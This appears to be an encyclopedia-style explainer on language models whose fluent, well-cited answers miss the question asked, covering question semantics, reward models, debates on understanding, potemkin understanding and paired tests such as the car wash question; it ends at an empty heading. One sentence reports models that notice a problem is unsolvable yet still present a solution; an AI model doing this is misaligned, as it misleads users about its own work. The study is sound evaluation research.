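# Fluent, well-cited answers from language models that miss the question asked

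## What it means for an answer to miss the question

A missed question is a case where a language model's answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked, or none at all. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and many of these chatbots search the web and link to sources. Their answers can read well, contain only true statements and link to pages that support every statement, and still miss the question. The failure is easy to overlook because a reader who checks the grammar, the facts and the links finds nothing wrong.

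### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether drug A lowers mortality compared with drug B in people over 65. One large, well-run trial compared the drugs in that age group and correctly found that people die at the same rate on either one. The drugs, the trial and the four answers below are fictional.

- The mechanism answer explains in two polished paragraphs that drug A blocks an enzyme, that blood vessels relax as a result, and that this eases the load on the heart. Every sentence is true and links to a page of the medicines regulator that supports it.
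- The mislinked answer states, in equally good prose, that people over 65 die at the same rate on either drug. It links to a trial report, but that trial enrolled only people under 50.
- The blog answer states that drug A lowers mortality in people over 65, which is false. It links to a patient's personal blog, where the same claim appears.
- The clumsy answer reads "over 65 no differnce in deaths A or B, trial checked this" and links to the right trial.

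| | Fluency | Citation support | Source suitability | Correctness | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism answer | good | good | good | good | fails |
| Mislinked answer | good | fails | good | good | good |
| Blog answer | good | good | fails | fails | good |
| Clumsy answer | fails | good | good | good | good |

Fluency is how well a text reads, whatever its content. Citation support is whether the linked page backs the sentence that cites it. Source suitability is whether the page is the right kind of source for the question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also scores suitability separately from citation support. Correctness is whether the statements in the answer are true. Responsiveness is the degree to which the answer settles the question the user asked. Graders often use "correct" more narrowly to mean that an answer gives the right reply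 to the question, which combines correctness with responsiveness. That usage leaves no good way to describe the mechanism answer, which contains no error.

Researchers have measured some of these qualities separately for several years. In early 2023, for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate responses from four commercial systems, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The raters scored how fluent each response was and, separately, whether it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". They also judged whether the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Liu and colleagues warn that a supported sentence may still be false, since the source may be wrong. Their helpfulness rating comes closest to measuring responsiveness, but it records a reader's impression, and a reader who does not know the answer may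 rate a response too highly.

The example that opens Liu and colleagues' paper is a response to a query about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence reports discoveries, but one of its two citations doesn't support it and the other supports only part of it. According to another sentence, the telescope will study the next interstellar object to come along. The linked NASA page fully supports that sentence, but a plan for future observations is not a discovery, so the sentence doesn't answer the query. Across the four systems, the responses that raters found more fluent and more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because responses copied from sources are easy to verify but include sentences that have little to do with the query.

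### When a statement answers a question

Linguists and philosophers have a standard account of what it takes to answer a question. It starts from the idea, set out by Dekker, Aloni and Groenendijk (2016) in *Questions*, that understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer, just as understanding a statement means knowing what the world would be like if it were true. The philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question presents a choice among propositions, which are its possible answers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, he gave no clear test for which propositions are possible answers.

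Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) give a more definite account in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. A question divides all the ways the world might be into cells, and two possibilities share a cell exactly when the complete true answer is the same in both. The cells do not overlap, and together they cover every possibility. To ask a question is to ask which cell contains the actual world. If Anna and Ben are the only people who matter, "Who is in Copenhagen?" has four cells: both of them, only Anna, only Ben, and neither.

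To define partial and complete answers, let J be the set of possibilities the asker still regards as open, and P the set of possibilities in which the answer is true. Once the asker accepts the answer, only the possibilities in both sets, J ∩ P, remain open.

- P is a partial answer if J ∩ P overlaps with fewer cells than J did, so that the answer rules out at least one cell.
- P is a complete answer if J ∩ P lies inside a single cell.

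"Anna is in Copenhagen" rules out two of the four cells, so it is a partial answer. Neither definition requires an answer to be true. A complete answer is false if the one cell it leaves does not contain the actual world.

On a strict reading, the drug question has two cells: drug A lowers mortality, or it does not. Any answer that rules out one cell is therefore complete, a result that Groenendijk and Stokhof found unsatisfactory. But somebody choosing between two drugs will also care whether drug A raises mortality, so the more natural reading has three cells: lower, the same, and higher. "Drug A does not raise mortality" is a partial answer on this reading, although it rules out nothing on the strict one.

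The mislinked answer and the clumsy answer both leave only the true cell, "the same". The blog answer leaves only "lower", so it is complete but false. The mechanism answer rules out every possibility in which drug A works in some other way, but it leaves possibilities in all three cells. Groenendijk and Stokhof allow that a statement can add to what the asker knows without bringing the asker any nearer to an answer.

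On this account, an answer to a different question can also answer the one asked, if the different question distinguishes more finely between the same possibilities. A full answer to "Who called?" also settles "Did Marco call?", and a table of death rates for both drugs in every age group would settle the drug question. A response can include extra material and still be responsive, as long as it contains a complete answer to the question asked.

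Whether a statement answers a question depends on what the asker already knows. Dekker and colleagues give the example of someone who asks who wants to join a trip to the beach and hears that Marco went to a party yesterday. This usually wouldn't answer the question, but friends who know that Marco is useless the day after a party would understand that he isn't coming. Similarly, a cardiologist who knew how drugs of that type compare in older patients might infer something about mortality from the mechanism answer, but most users could not. A grader with expert knowledge may therefore pass an answer that leaves the question unanswered for the person who asked it.

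The number of possibilities an answer rules out also doesn't show how useful it is. Dekker and colleagues describe a traveller at a junction who wants the one Thai restaurant in the area and could go in any of four directions. The answer "northeast or southwest" rules out half of them, but the traveller still does not know which way to turn. In the drug example, an answer's usefulness depends on the decision. "It does not raise mortality" is enough for a patient who will take drug A unless it is the more dangerous one, but not for a hospital that would pay extra for drug A only if it saved lives.

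### Where the account strains

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, the alternatives the asker contrasts it with, and the kind of reason the asker wants. The wording often gives only the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Art is a vegan, is allergic to chocolate, and has fruit for dessert. His veganism explains why he has fruit rather than ice cream, and his allergy explains why he has fruit rather than chocolate. A reply that cites the allergy is true but misses the question if the asker had ice cream in mind. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no limits on what counts as a relevant reason, so almost anything could answer almost any why-question. Graders of open-ended answers face a practical version of this problem, since they have to decide which contrast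 the user meant before marking a miss.

Other questions rest on a false assumption. Suppose a user asks by how much drug A lowers mortality, when it does not lower mortality at all. Any percentage would fit the form of the question but be false, so the best reply is to tell the user that the drug has no such effect. Theorists call this a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct answer. For judging language models, it makes more sense to treat it as responsive, because it settles the matter the user raised.

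Missing evidence calls for a similar allowance. If nobody had ever run the trial, "no trial has compared these drugs in people over 65" would leave all three possible answers open, but no honest reply could do better. A user who asks a search system a medical question is in effect asking what the evidence shows. "Nobody knows" is then a fourth possible answer, and it is the one this reply gives.

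The hardest cases are those in which the purpose of a request differs from its wording. Cheikes (1992), in *Planning Responses from High-Level Goals*, wrote that it had long been acknowledged that dialogue systems must often address the purpose behind a query as well as its literal content. Dekker and colleagues give the example "Do you know who Sandra Roelofs is?" In a classroom, "the Dutch wife of the former Georgian president" is a good answer, but at a party where the asker wants to speak to her, the right response is to point her out. Purpose also determines how much an answer should include. Strictly, a complete answer to "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" would list every shop in town that sells one, but most people who ask want one shop nearby.

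The philosopher David Braun rejects the premise of the discussion so far. He argued in 2006 that to answer a question is to provide information about its subject matter. By this definition, "A person more than three inches tall" answers "Who is Hong Oak Yun?", and the mechanism answer presumably answers the drug question. Braun accepts that such an answer may be of no use to the person who asked, but he considers this a practical failing and still counts it as an answer. The user is equally badly off whether or not it is called an answer. Braun's definition is too broad to be a basis for measurement, because nearly any text on the right topic would pass. The cell account, with allowances for corrective answers, missing evidence and purpose, at least separates the mechanism answer from the other three.

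### Common ways to miss

Missed questions take several forms, and one answer can fall under more than one of them.

- A familiar question in place of the one asked: a user retells the riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy, but states that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the answer explains that the surgeon is his mother.
- A neighbouring question: the user asks about drug A against drug B, and the answer reports a trial of drug A against a placebo.
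- A general overview: the answer goes through the uses, doses and side effects of both drugs and never compares deaths.
- Only part of the question: the user asks about mortality and about falls, and the answer covers mortality alone.
- The literal wording without its purpose: the user wants to wash a car, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road, and gets the advice to walk.

An answer to part of a question rules out some cells, so it is a partial answer and has some value. A general overview may rule out none, however much information it contains. An answer to a neighbouring question is the most likely to mislead a reader, because it often has the right form. "Yes, it reduced deaths by a fifth" looks like a complete answer to the drug question until the reader notices that the comparison was with a placebo.

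### How a model comes to write a cited answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually followed more probable. This procedure produces fluency more or less directly, but responsiveness less directly, because it has no separate measure of whether a reply settled a question. The model can learn to be responsive only from text in which people did answer each other's questions. Training can also lead to the surgeon mistake, because when a user's question closely resembles a famous one, the famous answer is a probable continuation, even if a changed detail has made it wrong.

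Developers then train the model further on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers build a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a score r(x, y). A common method fits the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ equals

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

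A wider gap between two answers' scores means a higher predicted probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, or have it write several drafts and keep the one with the best score. Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, a reward model can in principle give a lower score to a polished answer that misses the question. It will learn to do so only if the raters noticed such misses and rated the answers lower for them.

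Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often have a language model grade answers instead. They prompt this automatic judge with a question, an answer and grading instructions, then use its grades in training and in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A judge that fails to detect when an answer misses the question can therefore reward the fault in training and leave it hidden in testing.

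A search-augmented model is a language model that searches the web and cites pages in its answer. Typically, the system turns the user's request into one or more search queries, retrieves pages, and places text from them in the model's input together with the request. The model then writes an answer with links. A miss can begin during the search. If the system searches for "drug A mortality" and leaves out drug B and the age limit, the pages it retrieves will mostly concern other comparisons and other patients. The model can summarise and cite those pages accurately and still answer a related question instead of the one the user asked.

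A deep research agent runs many such searches and writes a long cited report. It usually divides the request into smaller questions, reads pages on each and assembles the results. Each time it divides the request, there is another chance that it will lose a condition the user set, such as the age limit. The user may then have to read the whole report to find out that the comparison is missing.

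## Theoretical arguments about what fluent answers show

People usually judge whether somebody understands a subject by listening to them talk about it. This works fairly well because few people can talk coherently and at length about something they do not understand. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether machines can be judged the same way. Some discuss only fluency, while others argue that even correct answers to the question asked would not show understanding.

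### Form and meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the most sweeping argument. They wrote it when the best-known language models were BERT and GPT-2, which were far weaker than today's. They use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and "communicative intent" to mean what a speaker wants to convey or bring about. Meaning, in their definition, links the two. It is a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and an intent the expression can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.

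1. Communicative intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives expressions, without the intents behind them or the things they refer to.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out M.
4. So a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, each with one stranded English speaker, A and B. The octopus learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A described similar things. A may well accept this reply. But when A is chased by a bear and asks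 how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

The octopus's reply about the catapult misses the question, since A asked for suggestions and got none. Bender and Koller argue that A might accept it anyway because people who write English normally intend something by it, so A reads an intent into the octopus's reply. Readers of a polished chatbot answer may do the same.

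Several replies attack the definition of meaning or the third premise. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) grants that the proof works under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the answer depends on the kind of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, roughly the way the word presents that thing. A model's internal representations could carry sense even if they lack reference. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a model trained only on A and B's messages could not cope outside their context, but argues that a language model could in principle master language much as people do.

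There is also evidence that text carries more information about the world than the third premise suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map language models' numerical representations of words onto the representations in vision models, precisely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. Bender and Koller anticipated part of this. They accept that internal representations capture similarities between words, but call these a weak reflection of meaning.

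The argument's second premise is the most serious obstacle to applying it today. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form, for example from photographs or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers now train chatbots on human preferences between answers, and many models also learn from images. A rater who prefers the answer that solved the problem gives the model some information about what the user wanted, so the conclusion does not cover these systems, at least not without further argument.

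Bender and Koller also use the octopus story to predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give usable advice in such cases. Their success doesn't refute the argument, because they learn from more than form, but it means the argument can't explain why a current chatbot misses a particular question. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a stronger octopus that A might never catch but whose messages would still have no meaning of their own, so no test of answers could confirm or refute that version.

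### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. They distinguish two abilities. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, a grasp of the situation and social understanding. Fluency depends on formal competence, but answering the question asked depends heavily on functional competence, because a system has to work out what the user wants and which facts would settle it.

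One argument starts from evidence about the human brain, whose language areas respond when people read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, can still play chess and do sums. The closest parallel to a fluent but empty answer is semantic dementia, in which people can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

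Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting the next word teaches formal competence well and functional competence unevenly. Models could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, yet had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was poor at adding three-digit ones. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* adds evidence from training. The model it followed began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, with no matching jump in its scores on mathematics and common-sense tests.

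One objection is that the brain evidence is disputed. Another is that models need not be organised like brains. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested this directly by looking in five models for the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks. A circuit is a small part of a model that can still perform a task when researchers disable the rest. If models had a separate language system, the formal circuits should overlap with one another but not with the functional ones. The formal circuits did overlap little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another. However, when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks than on formal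 ones. The separation in models is therefore partial at best.

A stronger objection is that the gap has narrowed. The failures that Mahowald and colleagues list come from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and models have since become much better at reasoning. But the warning about fluency does not depend on models being bad at functional tasks. It depends on how much more often fluency accompanies a responsive answer than a miss. In terms of odds, once a reader has seen that an answer is fluent,

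odds of responsive = prior odds × P(fluent | responsive) / P(fluent | missed).

Suppose that students write fluently in 90% of the answers that address the question and in 30% of those that miss it. Fluency then triples the odds that a student's answer addresses the question. If a model writes fluently in 99% of the answers that address the question and 98% of those that miss it, fluency multiplies the odds by only 1.01. These figures are invented, but for any model that writes well about everything, the multiplier must be close to one. Readers who are used to judging students' answers by their fluency therefore learn almost nothing by judging such a model's answers the same way.

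### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block questioned whether even good answers would be enough to show that a machine thinks. He started from Alan Turing's proposal to credit a machine with thought if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Human judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a short program from the 1960s, picked out key words and returned stock replies. It answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

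Block therefore removes the judge and considers the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He argues against this view by imagining a machine whose programmers have written down a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of limited length. The machine only looks up each reply. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he wrote that the machine can respond intelligently to any remark within the limit, yet it "has the intelligence of a juke-box". If that is right, sensible answers do not guarantee intelligence, and it matters how a system produces them. Block does not require a system to work the way a human brain does, and he allows that Martians with quite different mechanisms could be intelligent.

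The best reply to Block is that nobody could build his memorising machine. If a conversation allows just ten sensible choices at each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated from physical limits on storing and transmitting information that such a machine could pass Turing's test for no more than a few seconds (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). Shieber (2006) concludes that good conversation can give statistical proof of intelligence, though not logical proof. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the machine's table must be exhaustive, because a vaguely imagined set of tricks would not make Block's point.

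No machine could store a table of every conversation, but a model can memorise answers to many popular questions, which is a more realistic worry. Mahowald and colleagues warn that models score far too well on tests whose questions appeared in their training text. A right answer to a famous riddle is therefore weak evidence compared with a right answer to a new question.

This suggests a testable definition of comprehension: a system comprehends questions to the extent that its answers change when, and only when, a change in a question's meaning changes the right answer. Block's complete table would pass such a test, and Block would say this shows the definition is too generous. That objection is weaker for machines we could build, provided the test includes enough new questions.

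### Potemkin understanding

Tests of language models often consist of exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that these exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet a good score persuades examiners that the student understands it. According to the paper, this works because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

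Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations possible for people, and F_l the set possible for language models.

- A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that anyone whose interpretation f is in F_h, and agrees with f* on all of S, must have f = f*.
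- A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on all of S but f ≠ f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, sham façades with nothing behind them.

A keystone is a set of questions that people can answer perfectly only if they understand the concept being tested. It works for models too if every way a model can misunderstand the concept is also a way a person can. If models can misunderstand in other ways, a perfect score on the keystone doesn't guarantee correct answers to the remaining questions.

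Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding, since people who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new examples that met set conditions, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

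The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Guessing gives the right answer half the time in classification, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share for that task to make a rate of 1 mean no better than chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
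| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" by ending the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said no. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers.

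Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average was 0.22, but scores ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. In a third test, models wrote, answered and graded new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly. The average potemkin rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, and o3-mini, at 0.66, did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.46. The researchers call these figures a lower bound, because a lenient grader misses failures. But the method can also overcount. The model is told to insert a subtle error into some answers, and if it fails to do so, the rate rises when the grader correctly accepts the answer.

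A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions too, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never measured how people do on the same tasks. They offer only selected examples of mistakes that they think people would not make. The lack of a measured human comparison is the study's main weakness, because its conclusion is about how models differ from people. They did try a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and performance on further questions rose only modestly. The post also argues that doubling makes the rates look larger. That criticism is fair for the classification rates, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.

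Some of the failures may not be conceptual. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was about 0.71 in game theory and 0.16 for psychological biases. The game theory prompts could ask for a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake constructing the table. Each model also gave only one response per concept, so its game theory rate is based on at most nine responses.

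All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there appears to be no direct replication on the leading models of 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) has the closest result. It gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. Models that failed typically named the altered law correctly but then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics. This error resembles the rhyme example, except that the model has to set aside physics that its training text repeats constantly.

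A potemkin differs from a missed question, since GPT-4o did attempt the rhyme, but the same gap between explaining a concept and applying it could cause a model to miss a question. For example, a model might correctly restate that the user wants a comparison of two drugs in people over 65, and then report a trial in younger patients.

### From a missed question to missing comprehension

The argument that a model did not understand a question because its answer missed the question assumes that a system that understood the question would have answered it. That assumption can fail in at least three ways.

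The question may be ambiguous. A why-question, for instance, often doesn't state its contrast, and a model that picks a contrast the asker didn't intend has still answered a reasonable reading. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do. It concludes that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with queries that invite a plausible inference. Some apparent failures may therefore be sensible readings that the test's designers did not intend.

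A model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that some models notice a problem has no solution but still present one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a test can make a model look less capable than it is, either by extracting its answers poorly or by testing it under different conditions from people.

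The model may also have learned a habit of writing overviews. If raters tend to prefer long, thorough answers, training on their preferences will favour a survey of both drugs over a one-line comparison of death rates, even if the model could have written the comparison. The survey still doesn't answer the user's question, but asking for a single sentence might be enough to fix this.

People also miss questions that they have the knowledge to answer. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud before answering, so they had not skipped the name, and they had been told that some questions might be faulty. The effect, now known as the Moses illusion, depends on how close the wrong name is in meaning to the right one. Moses,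 like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, and few people would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon.

People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say "two", when they should reply that it was Noah. They have answered a similar question, but nobody would conclude that they cannot understand English or have never heard of Noah. One missed question is equally weak evidence that a model lacks understanding or knowledge. The parallel is limited, since people and models could make the same mistake for different reasons. The Moses illusion also does not refute Mancoridis and colleagues, who are concerned with general concepts rather than single facts. But it does show that people commonly know something and fail to apply it, so a claim that models do this in an inhuman way needs a measured comparison with people.

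### What each view predicts

The other views yield predictions about answers, but Block's complete table and the octopus that A never detects do not, because both are defined to behave exactly like a competent speaker.

| Explanation of a miss | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on form alone | Models trained only on text fail when an answer depends on the world outside it, however much text they see | Such models succeed reliably in new situations |
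| Formal without functional competence | Answers that miss the question read as well as those that answer it | The prose gets worse when the answer misses |
| Memorised answers (a partial table) | Accuracy falls when a small edit changes the right answer to a famous question | Accuracy is equal on the original and the edited question |
| Potemkin understanding | Models explain a question correctly and then miss it, in ways that people do not | People make the same errors about as often |
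| Unused knowledge | Pointing out the overlooked detail restores the right answer | The model still fails after the hint |
| A habit of writing overviews | Asking for one sentence restores the right answer | Short answers miss as often as long ones |
| Ambiguity | Misses cluster on questions that people also read in different ways | Models miss questions that everyone reads the same way |

Some of these predictions overlap. If a model explains a question correctly and then answers it wrongly, the result fits both potemkin understanding and unused knowledge. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to add a hint and test people on the same items. A wrong answer to an edited riddle fits both memorised answers and unused knowledge. A model that always suspects a trick would do well on edited questions without reading any of them closely, and this would show only when it got the originals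 wrong. A paired test guards against this by including both versions and scoring them together.

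## Tests that change the question slightly

A model that answers a single question correctly may have taken in every detail, but it may also have repeated a memorised answer or followed a habit that happened to give the right result. A paired test helps to separate these explanations. It uses two versions of the question, with one detail changed so that the right answers differ. A model that ignores that detail will get one of them wrong.

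### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots of a plan to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The exchange spread widely, and sceptics took it as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*.

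Later that month the software company Opper asked 53 models the question, requiring each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 models chose "drive" on a single run. When Opper ran every model ten more times, only 5 chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right on some runs, and 33 never were. The models that chose "walk" typically explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Both points are true, and walking would be good advice for someone who did not need to bring a car.

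Some of the right answers were as poorly reasoned as the wrong ones. Sonar, a search-augmented model from Perplexity, first chose "drive" without mentioning that the car needed to be at the car wash. It cited studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency and argued that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten further runs, it made the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk. A grader who checked only the first choice would have accepted a fluent, cited answer even though its reasoning was unrelated to washing a car.

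Some people missed the question too. The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs.

### How to score a pair

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, note that a model could recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving in general. They suggest changing the reason for the trip. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car isn't needed and walking is the better choice. If a model recommends driving in both cases, there is no evidence that it uses the reason for the trip.

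They call the version with the hidden requirement "active" and the version without it "removed". Let p_A be how often a model chooses the option that the requirement calls for, here driving, in the active version. Let p_R be how often it chooses the same option in the removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R.

S is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for a model that answers both versions the same way, whether it always answers "drive", always answers "walk" or picks between them at random.

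A model can lose selectivity in two ways. Under-activation, 1 − p_A, is how often it misses a requirement that applies, as in the original car wash failure. Over-activation, p_R, is how often it acts on a requirement that does not apply, such as by advising someone to drive 50 metres for a gift card.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions:

B = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2.

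A one-sided test, which uses only active versions, reports p_A. The amount by which this overstates balanced accuracy is

p_A − B = p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)],

which is half the difference between over-activation and under-activation. A one-sided test therefore flatters a model that applies requirements too often, and is too harsh on a model that mostly misses them.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every active version of the pairs described below (p_A = 1.00), but it also chose the same option in 18% of trials on the removed versions (p_R = 0.18). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. The one-sided score of 1.00 is therefore 0.09 too high, which is half of p_R because the model's under-activation is zero.

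### Distance against purpose

Li and colleagues also measured how models weigh the distance against the reason for the trip. They used seven models with published weights, so that they could read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when a model favours walking. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

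If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car wash score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. None of the seven models did this. Their car wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash made driving more likely, but six models still favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Scenarios about a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar curves.

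GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Comparing it with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that got the question wrong, shows why.

| | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Average difference over all distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

Changing the purpose of the trip moved Qwen3-4B's score four times as far, on average, as GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly because it had very little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. A test with only the car wash question would have ranked it above Qwen3-4B, which responded more strongly to the reason for the trip.

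A car wash score that falls with distance is not in itself a mistake, since a sensible person would also be more certain about driving if the car wash were 100 kilometres away. The method also makes the model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. When Opper had GPT-OSS-120B choose and explain, the model chose "drive" only once in ten runs, so its success with forced answers may not carry over to ordinary use.

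### Five hundred everyday choices

To measure how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices. In each basic scenario, one option has an obvious attraction, such as a short distance or a low price, but fails an unstated requirement. For example, a nearby shop may be closed, or a handy tool may be unable to do the job. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and an automatic judge graded the answers.

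On the 142 basic scenarios, the models were right in 84.2% of trials on average. They did worst when something had to be present at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, averaging 61.5% on these scenarios compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the attraction became weaker, for instance when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

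HOB also contains 141 rewritten scenarios in which the requirement no longer applies. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9%, which suggests that some right answers to the basic scenarios came from a tendency to choose the cautious option. But the rewrites changed too much to confirm this. The basic and rewritten scenarios differed by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs Li and colleagues checked met their later standard for a minimal change.

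### One hundred minimal pairs

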